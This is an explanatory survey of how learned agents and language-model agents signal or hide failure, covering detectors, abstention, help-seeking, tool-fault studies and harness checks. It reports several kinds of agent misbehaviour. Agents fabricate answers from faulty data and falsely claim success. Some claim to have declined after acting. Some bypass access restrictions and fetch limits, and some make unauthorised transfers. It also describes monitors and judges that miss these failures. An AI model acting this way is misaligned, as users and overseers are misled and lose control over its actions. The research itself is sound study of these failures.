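No single detector was best for every change. On average, each caught between 52% and 65% of the preventable drops in time, with false-positive rates between 81% and 85%. The heavy box, for example, is hard to detect in time because its weight isn't apparent until the arm tries to lift it. With that box, the detector that looked only at single states caught 10% of the preventable drops in time, while the one that predicted the effect of each action caught 43%.

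So detection could have prevented more than half of the avoidable drops, but it would also have stopped the arm in most of the runs that needed no help. Haider and colleagues call this kind of detection overly sensitive and not very specific. They worked this out from replays, without running the detectors live, and freezing the arm was the only response they tried.

Other responses can get the robot moving again. *Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) describes a walking robot whose detector also marks the part of the camera image that caused the alarm. If the problem is on one side, the robot turns away from it; otherwise, it retraces its last steps. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help. The robot completed a difficult 300-metre route, indoors and outdoors, without human intervention. A false alarm makes such a robot take a short detour instead of abandoning the task.

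### Learners that have to say "I don't know"

The detectors so far are added to a policy that never abstains by itself. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, made abstention part of the definition of learning. For every input, their learner must either give an answer or say "I don't know", after which it observes the right answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate to within a chosen margin, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

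Suppose the truck has to learn the weight limit of a bridge, which is known to be a whole number of tonnes from 1 to 10. The learner keeps a list of all the limits that fit what it has observed. Once an engineer has confirmed that 4 tonnes is safe and 7 tonnes isn't, only 4, 5 and 6 remain. Under all three limits, 3 tonnes is safe and 8 tonnes isn't, so the learner answers for those loads. A load of 5 tonnes is safe if the limit is 5 or 6 but not if it is 4, so the learner says "I don't know" and the engineer supplies the answer. Each answer from the engineer removes at least one possible limit, so the learner says "I don't know" at most nine times.

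The guarantee assumes that the correct rule is on the list. If the bridge is also too narrow for the truck, every weight limit on the list is wrong, and the learner will confidently approve a light load. Robust planning with a list of possible preconditions makes the same assumption. Large neural networks are harder still, because nobody can list all the functions that fit their training data and check whether they agree.

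### No detector for every kind of shift

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) proved that in several settings no algorithm can reliably learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar situation without such a list. Their work extends results that Fang and colleagues published in 2022.

One obstacle is that a detector can't flag a change that doesn't affect its input. Suppose a familiar bridge has developed a crack on its underside. From the road, the truck's camera gets the same image as before, so a detector that uses only this image will produce the same result whether or not the bridge is cracked. More training images wouldn't help. A detector that first condenses its inputs can also miss changes that do appear in the images, because different inputs can have the same summary. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a shift that changes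 the images but not their summaries.

The theorems don't rule out useful detectors. Fang and Li also found that the conditions for some of the theorems may not hold in practice, and they give conditions under which detection can be learned. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of success from *uniform* learning, where one amount of data must be enough for every case the setting allows, to *non-uniform* learning, where the amount can depend on the case. Several of the negative results then become positive. An engineer who claims that a detector works therefore has to say which kinds of shift it is meant to detect.

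### Asking for help

Detecting an unfamiliar situation doesn't determine what the agent should do next. Plaut argues that training can't always determine this in advance. If a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase there, its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot needs information from somebody else.

Trial and error won't always supply that information either. Suppose the truck comes to two unmarked bridges, one sound and one that will collapse. If it tries one to learn which is which, it may fall into the river. Plaut uses a similar example to show that no learner can guarantee a good result in such a world without further assumptions.

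One solution is a *mentor* who shows the agent what to do when it asks. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can then do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. Over *T* steps, both the shortfall from the mentor's reward and the number of requests grow more slowly than *T*. If the requests grew like the square root of *T*, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The proof needs the following:

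- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks.
- What the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as they become less similar.
- The agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are.
- The set of possible policies is simple enough to learn, in a technical sense that is standard in learning theory.

Exact measurement is the least realistic of these, given how unreliable the detectors above are. A dispatcher also can't answer a hundred trucks at once. Plaut recommends that an agent wait or switch to a safe fallback until help arrives.

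Liaw and Plaut (2026) dealt with the case in which there is no mentor. At each step, their agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns a reward of zero. The policy's reward is positive in fully familiar situations but may be very negative in others. To make cautious exploration possible, they assume that the reward changes gradually. If *r*(0) is the reward in the familiar case and *L* the fastest rate of change, the reward at distance *d* is at least

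*r*(*d*) ≥ *r*(0) − *L* × *d*

With *r*(0) = 1 and *L* = 0.5, the agent can lose at most 0.5 in a situation at distance 3. That loss is small enough for the agent to try its policy there, and it stops once it has enough evidence that the result is bad. It always abstains in very unfamiliar situations, even though its policy would succeed in some of them. Over time, its average shortfall from the best possible policy goes to zero.

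Besides gradual change, this proof requires that the agent can measure its distance from the familiar case and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution. A moving truck's camera images aren't independent, because each follows from the one before. The weak bridge doesn't satisfy the assumption of gradual change, because a load just under the limit crosses safely and a slightly heavier one brings the bridge down. The depot can therefore lose its truck even when the load is close to familiar ones.

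## Do language-model agents say when they cannot do a task?

A language-model agent is a learned agent that can state in words that it is stuck. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Other software gives the model a task, carries out the *tool calls* it writes, such as requests to query a database or send an email, and adds each result to the text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

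Like the policy that steers the depot's truck, a language model returns an output for every input. Because its outputs are text, it can write "I can't find a way to deliver to this houseboat" without engineers adding a special action for it. It can also write "Your parcel is on its way", even if that is false. Which one it writes depends on its training and on what its tools return, so researchers have to make agents fail and count how often they report it.

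### 2,100 runs with faulty tools

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, did this with 30 tasks in which agents had to read files, query databases, request web pages and run commands. In each run, they set one tool call to fail. They used nine types of fault, including timeouts, locked databases, permission denials and truncated results, where a tool returns only part of the data and no error message. Some faults cleared up on half of the retries and others never did, but every task had another way to reach the right answer.

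Four agents did 525 of these runs each. A separate language model compared each final answer with the known solution and sorted it into one of three groups. A *correct* answer gave the right result, a *fabrication* stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and an *honest failure* reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Overall, 45.6% of runs ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication.

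| Agent's model | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Honest share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% |

Honest failures include runs where the agent gave no answer, so 37.1% is an upper limit on how often the agents failed loudly.

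The outcome also depended on the type of fault. These are five of the nine:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated results | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct answer was $48,750. The 38.3% for truncated results is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row.

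Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault affects how an agent fails more than the model does. The fault type explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model did, but the two explained only about 6% and 4% of it, respectively. Most of the variation had other causes, probably including the task itself.

### Plausible data is harder to notice than a refusal

The researchers broke the same tool call in three ways to test whether the content of the tool's reply mattered. The agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek's rate was 25% with partial data and zero with the unavailable message. The smallest Llama's rates differed little, at 37% and 33%.

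Agents fabricated answers more often after receiving faulty data than after repeatedly retrying a failed call. When a call kept returning an error, agents that retried it at least three times failed honestly in 82.2% of runs and fabricated in 7.0%. When the data was truncated or corrupted, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid and builds its answer on it.

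The same is true of the depot's planner. A visible gap, such as the missing entry for the island's airfield, tends to produce a signal, but a plausible error, such as the wrong entry for truck 2, goes unnoticed.

Language-model agents signal failure less dependably than planners do. A planner can't use an action unless it can prove all of the action's preconditions, whereas a language model can always write an answer without the data. The agents did so in 15.3% of runs after a permission denial.

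Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. The rate fell from 15% to 6% after a permission denial but went from 38% to 40% with truncated data, presumably because the agents had no reason to think the instruction applied. Writing out their reasoning before acting reduced fabrication more than the instruction did. When the researchers made the agents act without this step, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose to 25.6% overall and to 52% with truncated data.

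### A monitor that compares the answer with the data

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor. After an error has appeared, a second language model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send advice, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor runs these checks:

1. It extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs.
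2. If the answer contains no value it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, it recalculates the number from the rows the agent received.
4. If the answer has passed so far, a language model checks whether it addresses the question in the task.

If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. Ordinary code does the first three checks. In an early version, a language model judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

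With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain probably came from the monitor's suggestions about what to try next, since its model was stronger than any of the agents. Haiku fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, the monitor didn't act because no error triggered it. The recalculation doesn't help either, because a sum over half the rows is correct for the rows the agent received. The plan validator VAL has the same problem when it gets the same faulty files as the planner.

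### Claims of success that the database contradicts

An agent can also fail when every tool works. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied *false success*, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent may tell a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of either.

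Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark measures success by comparing the final database with the correct one. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and people who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

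The other benchmark was AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate email, payment and music apps. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording.

| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
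| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a claim of success is false. In tau2-bench there were 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. If the agents also claimed success every time they succeeded, about 7% of their claims were false.

The telecoms result may offer a way to reduce the problem. In that domain, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so a false claim is easier to expose. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one domain worked this way and it also differed from the others in other ways.

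The AppWorld figure is less representative than it looks. It leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. It also leaves out two agent designs that record "success" whenever they finish, whatever the result. The models, which included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were old.

### Why language-model judges missed false success

Companies often use a second language model, a *judge*, to read an agent's transcript and decide whether the agent did the task. Advani tested five judges with five different prompts on tau2-bench. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, didn't improve on this.

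The judges relied heavily on the agent's choice of words. They gave transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" much higher completion scores than transcripts in which the agent reported a problem, whatever had happened. Removing the last message produced the best score, by a small margin. In AppWorld, where the judges read lists of commands, they tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. The best score in AppWorld was 0.54.

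Simple statistical classifiers did better. Advani trained one on labelled transcripts, using counts of words and word pairs, and it scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen. A similar classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld's commands. But the tau2-bench classifier learned the vocabulary of its domain, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

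Advani also reports that if people review the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but about 45% of the judge's, so even perfect flagging of a tenth of the judge's set could have caught at most 22% of them. The difference in AUROC is better evidence, since that measure doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

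Reviewing agents have missed silent failures in software too. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code with known security risks. In 170 of them, the code passed its tests but still had a security flaw, which the reviewing agents in some of the systems had also failed to stop. In almost half of these cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate may be lower today.

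### How well does stated confidence predict success?

A user can ask an agent how confident it is instead of relying on what it volunteers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents rated their own confidence after each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

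Such ratings can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the success rate. To measure it, the researchers put tasks with similar ratings into bins and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*₍b₎ / *N*) × |success rate in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

where *n*₍b₎ is the number of tasks in bin *b* and *N* the total. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate successes from failures, measured by the AUROC.

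An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Suppose the depot's agent succeeds with 80 of 100 deliveries and gives each of them a confidence of 80%. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, so the dispatcher can't tell from these scores which 20 deliveries to check.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended, it has hardly changed and has worsened in some of the newest models. So a recent agent's average confidence is a fair estimate of how often it succeeds, but its confidence rating on a single open-ended task may not help anyone decide whether to check the result. The agent also gives this rating after it has acted, which is too late to stop an action such as sending a truck.

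Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The agents appeared more overconfident on the full set, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct answer count as a mistake. Any such errors in tau2-bench would have inflated Advani's count of false successes too.

### Tasks that an agent should decline

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. They used an automated system to generate all 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it wrong to go ahead with the second. In one pair, both tasks ask the agent to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy. In the second task, the file is dated 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should point out the conflict or ask about it.

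An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and declines the second. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most 25% of pairs on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should do but only 59.1% of those they should decline.

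Agents were best at declining when they lacked a necessary tool, where the average score for pairs was 67%, compared with 28% when two sources contradicted each other. This fits the tool-fault results, because a missing tool is an obvious gap, while each of two conflicting dates looks plausible by itself. In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light only during the task, the agents had already received the result that revealed it.

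Taken together, the runs that called for declining ended as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no critical action, and declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't say it was declining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

An agent that stops without explanation is like a fail-silent component, so someone else has to notice that the work isn't done. The rarest outcome is the worst, because the agent falsely tells the user that nothing has happened. In a related failure, several agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other, leaving the customer without a flight.

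Agents weren't noticeably more careful with tasks that altered data, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They refused in 63.0% of runs with those tasks and in 62.0% of runs with tasks that only required a report.

### Do stronger models report failure more often?

Stronger models fail less often, but they don't reliably report a larger share of their failures. In the tool-fault study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than three times as many correct answers as the smallest Llama, but a smaller share of its unsuccessful runs ended with an honest report. DeepSeek did better on both measures. In Advani's data, false success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before it answers, and it tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking.

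Liu and colleagues compared older and newer models in four families. Claude and Gemini models improved at declining tasks by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at doing tasks but worse at declining them. However, the Claude and Gemini comparisons don't separate the effects of age and size, because each starts with a smaller model (Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and ends with a larger one (Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Within a single model, succeeding at one task in a pair was almost unrelated to correctly declining the other.

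A model's training may matter more than its size. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files and databases. A common failure was to replace something missing with a plausible substitute, as the depot's agent might send a parcel to Janssen because it couldn't find a customer called Jansen. On some tasks involving uncertainty, Llama 4 Maverick was only slightly better than a model with less than a tenth of its parameters. DeepSeek V3.1 was much more reliable, which Roig attributes mainly to additional training by trial and error, because an earlier model with the same architecture scored lower.

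None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 as agents, so newer models may do better.

### Working around a refusal

An agent that is blocked can also look for a workaround. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents with its Claude models into four categories, two of which are workarounds. In one, Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the incidents involved US government websites. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. A list of incidents can't show how often Claude stops when it should.

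Workarounds are hard to train away because they are often what the user wants. In the main tool-fault test, the software didn't let agents change file permissions. The researchers lifted this block on 24 tasks where the agent couldn't open a file. DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9% because it could now give itself access, while the smallest Llama reached only 4.2%. The workaround counted as a success, but an agent gets the same "permission denied" message whether someone set the permission by mistake or wanted to keep the agent out.

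Other workarounds were clearly wrong. In the abstention tests, Claude Opus 4.7 once used a different tool to avoid a check the task required. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers in the simulation.

This is a real difference from a planner, which can only combine actions that people have described. If the depot's gate is locked and the domain model contains no action for opening it, the planner reports that there is no plan. A language-model agent might find the gate code in an old email. The lock gave the agent a loud signal, but if the truck gets through, the person who locked the gate receives no signal at all. (The software around an agent can enforce some limits so that they don't depend on the model's choice.)

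### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Even a small error rate matters when an agent has to repeat a task. If each answer had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers would be

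0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

The real errors were more concentrated. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family, it usually made mistakes on only one of the four versions and solved the other three every time. A depot agent with this pattern would read the house numbers in three photos correctly every time but keep misreading the fourth, though all four look equally clear to a person.

A model therefore fails in small areas surrounded by questions it answers correctly, and human judgement is a poor guide to where these areas are. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, such as a key condition in a well-known riddle.

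The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged on questions they got right, so it isn't clear whether a hedge is a useful warning.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so the error rates are higher than for easy questions. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-only agent would avoid those.

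### One assistant in daily use

When an agent doesn't signal a failure, the failure must be detected some other way. In Wu's personal-assistant system, people caught about 70% of the silent failures, and 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks reported no problem during most of the incidents.

In one incident, an explicit error turned into plausible text:

1. A malformed character in a web page caused one request to a language model to fail with an error message.
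2. A logging mistake stored the error message in a file meant for summaries of the day's notes.
3. Another language model read the file, looked for common themes and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
4. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

The agents in the tool-fault study usually handled explicit errors better than plausible data, but those errors arrived as replies to tool calls. Here the message appeared in the input meant for notes, and the model was instructed to identify themes, not to check whether the notes were genuine. Changing where the program wrote its log messages was enough to break the chain.

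In another incident, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file whose name had a special meaning for the surrounding software. This switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code. The software removed the code before sending each reply, so the user received nothing for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

Wu also checked whether the system's own audit could have caught the first 15 incidents beforehand. It could not have fully caught any of them, though it gave a partial warning in two. Most of the failures involved something that no existing check covered. Checks that Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the problem in 13 of the 15 cases if it recurred.

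These figures come from one system with one human operator, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents. The system now has an AI program that reviews the previous day's output. This program has found real problems, including an invented claim, but it once reported that a passage was missing when it was there. Wu also spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages as an ordinary user would, and this still finds more problems than the automated checks do.

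## What happens when one agent mixes written procedures and learned parts?

When an agent combines written procedures with learned parts, one part can hide a failure that another part signals. The depot could have a language model fill gaps in its handbook, use a camera system to supply the planner's facts, or put written checks around a learned agent. The dispatcher would find out different things about a failure in each case.

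### A language model that fills gaps in the handbook

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, describe an HTN planner that turns to a language model when its own methods fail. Their example resembles the island parcel: a package has to travel by truck, plane and truck again, but the library has no method for the flight. An ordinary HTN planner would return failure at this point. ChatHTN does the following instead:

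1. It sends ChatGPT the task, its intended effects, the current facts and the available actions, and requests a breakdown into steps.
2. In a second request, it has ChatGPT match these steps to actions from the list.
3. It puts the actions at the front of its remaining tasks, followed by a *verifier task*.
4. It continues planning as usual and simulates each action in turn.

A verifier task is an artificial action that changes nothing. Its preconditions are the effects the original task should have had, in this case that the package is at the destination airport. If the package isn't there after the simulated steps, the verifier can't run and the planner backtracks. HTN tasks don't normally have stated effects, so an author has to write them for every task.

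The researchers tested one problem in each of three domains: parcel transport, a household robot and a search-and-rescue drone. With its full library of methods, ChatHTN solved all three without querying ChatGPT. They then removed either a single method or all the methods for one task. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, they allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN found a plan in every case, usually on the first attempt, though one parcel problem took all five. When they made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, but ChatHTN rejected them and reported failure after three or four requests.

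### What the verifier guarantees

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues show that ChatHTN is sound, meaning that any plan it returns achieves the stated effects of its tasks. This guarantee holds only within the planner's model. If the model has no weight limit for bridges, the verifier will accept a generated plan that sends a loaded truck over a weak bridge. The guarantee also covers only the stated effects. If a task's only stated effect is that the parcel has arrived, the plan can leave the truck at the customer's house.

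A generated plan can bypass a written rule. Suppose the air method accepts parcels up to 5 kg, but the action for loading the plane has no weight limit. The method doesn't apply to a 10 kg parcel, so ChatHTN queries ChatGPT, which may propose loading the parcel onto the plane. ChatHTN can accept this plan because it checks the preconditions of each action but not those of the method that the actions replace. Bypassing the limit helps if the limit was a mistake, but if the method's author had a good reason for it, it should have been a precondition of the loading action.

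Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that their hand-written methods needed verifiers too. These methods always gave correct plans on their own, but some plans failed to achieve their tasks once ChatGPT's steps were mixed in. Suppose the depot's hand-written loading method always uses truck 1, so the unloading method only unloads truck 1. If ChatGPT's steps load a parcel into truck 2 instead, every action in the plan can still run, because unloading an empty truck is allowed, but the parcel never leaves truck 2. ChatHTN therefore adds a verifier after every method, including the hand-written ones.

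The dispatcher also learns less from an empty result than before, because ChatGPT might give a better answer on another attempt. When ChatHTN does find a plan, the dispatcher doesn't learn that the air method is missing unless the system logs its requests to ChatGPT.

### Learning methods from the answers

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, extended ChatHTN so that it keeps ChatGPT's successful answers as new methods. Once the verifier has passed, the system replaces specific names with variables and works out when the method applies. It does this by *goal regression*, which starts from the desired effects and works backwards. If *g* is the set of facts needed after an action *a*, the facts needed before it are

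(*g* − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

For a flight to the island, this gives:

- After unloading, the parcel must be on the island.
- Before unloading, the parcel must be on the plane and the plane on the island.
- Before flying, the parcel must be on the plane and the plane at the mainland airfield.
- Before loading, the parcel and the plane must both be at the mainland airfield.

The last line becomes the method's precondition, and the method then works for any parcel, plane and pair of airfields.

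Xu and Muñoz-Avila removed one method at a time from two complete libraries and ran ten random problems each time. With learning, the planner sent fewer requests to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems. Each request is another chance of a wrong answer. If ChatGPT were right 90% of the time, the probability of getting five separate requests all right would be 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, whereas a planner that reused the first answer would need ChatGPT to be right only once.

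Both versions struggled when the missing method was for the main task, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan. The learned methods are also fixed sequences of actions. A method learned at a site with two survivors rescues exactly two, so the planner has to query ChatGPT again when there are three.

A faulty learned method would do more damage than a faulty answer, because the planner would reuse it whenever its preconditions held. The verifier keeps out methods that don't achieve their stated effects. But both the verifier and the regression use the domain model, so if flying has no weather condition in the model, the learned method won't have one either. The planner no longer needs ChatGPT for that task, so later uses of the method won't appear in a log of requests to ChatGPT.

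### Cameras that supply the facts

A learned part can also supply the facts that a planner starts from. In *UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model receives a photo of the scene, an instruction and a domain file. It writes the starting facts and the goal, and a classical planner then looks for a plan. Learned models also wrote the domain file from videos of robots at work.

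The system succeeded in 85% of 100 tasks, such as stacking blocks and tidying a kitchen. Ye and colleagues give the causes of its planning failures as percentages, which correspond to about 15 cases:

| Cause | Share of failures | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding error, such as a misidentified or misplaced object | 53.4% | 8 |
| Missing coverage, where the domain file lacks a necessary action or type of fact | 33.3% | 5 |
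| Misread goal, such as a reversed stacking order | 13.3% | 2 |

In one of their examples, the robot has to take corn out of a covered pot, and the action for picking it up requires the pot to be open. If the domain file had no action for removing the lid, the planner would find no way to open the pot and would return no plan. But if the vision-language model failed to detect the lid and listed the pot as open, the planner would return a valid plan without that step, and the robot would hit the lid when it reached for the corn.

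Gaps in the domain file's coverage can also lead to a valid but wrong plan. If the file can't express part of the goal, the model may write an easier goal, and the planner then produces a plan for that. Ye and colleagues list the causes of the failures but don't report how many ended without a plan.

A verifier task wouldn't catch the overlooked lid, because it checks a simulated state that starts from the same wrong fact. Taking a new photo before each step might catch it, if the vision-language model didn't miss the lid again. In the tests, human experts made the final judgement on each plan, so they could notice plans that were valid but wrong. The researchers also assumed perfect control of the robot's movements and a full view of the scene, so a robot working alone would have more ways to fail.

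### Written checks around a language-model agent

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) put written checks around agents that get their data through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. An API may ignore a misspelled filter and still return a success code. Of 15 public research APIs, 10 did this for at least one plausible misspelling. One returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.

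Their system, SilentGuard, is part of the *harness*, the ordinary code that runs the agent's tool calls. Its main check uses a rule that any correct count must satisfy:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose the depot has 60 fragile parcels, 12 of them for the island. The agent requests the number of fragile island parcels, and the harness also requests the number of fragile parcels going elsewhere and the total number of fragile parcels. The first two counts should add up to the third, 12 + 48 = 60. If the API ignores the destination, all three requests return 60, so the first two counts add up to 120 instead of 60.

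SilentGuard treats this check as *exact*, because it should never fail if the API applies its filters correctly. Other exact checks test whether the API's documentation lists the filter and whether every returned record matches it. *Learned* checks come from patterns in earlier correct responses, such as the usual type of a field, and can raise false alarms. If a pattern held in *n* correct examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1 / (*n* + 2). The harness then follows these rules:

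1. If a result passes every check, release it.
2. If it fails, repeat the call once and release the new result if that passes.
3. If it fails again and the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%, withhold the value.
4. Otherwise, show the value with a warning.

A learned check would need at least 98 correct examples to justify withholding a value. No learned check had that many in the tests, so they only produced warnings. If the agent reports a count that hasn't passed, the harness rejects it up to twice and then answers that the count can't be determined.

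### Evidence and the power to block

Dip and colleagues tested seven openly available models on counting tasks with six types of silent fault. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers under faults from 74.0% to 1.7%, while accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. For three GPT-5.6 models, it reduced the share of wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

A second experiment separated the effect of having evidence from the effect of blocking an answer. A language-model judge reviewed the results, either with or without the counts from the extra requests. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or a decision that the harness enforced. These are the shares of wrong answers under faults:

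| Judge | Advice only | Harness blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra counts | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| With the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking results achieved almost nothing when the judge had only the original response, because a plausible wrong count contains no sign of the fault. Giving the judge extra counts also achieved almost nothing when its verdict was only advice, because the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs where this judge flagged it. Telling agents they could answer "cannot be determined" made warnings from the check more useful, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% between models.

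SilentGuard makes new requests, whereas the monitor in the tool-fault study had only the rows the agent had received. But SilentGuard sends those requests to the same API, so it misses a fault that distorts all the counts consistently. For example, if the API counts every destination that starts with "Port" as "Port", its counts can be wrong and still add up.

SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers by giving no answer. Dip and colleagues calculated from their measurements what would happen if a quarter of tasks had a fault. With SilentGuard, the agents would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Per 100 tasks, SilentGuard would reduce wrong answers from about 22 to 2, but there would also be about 3 fewer correct ones.

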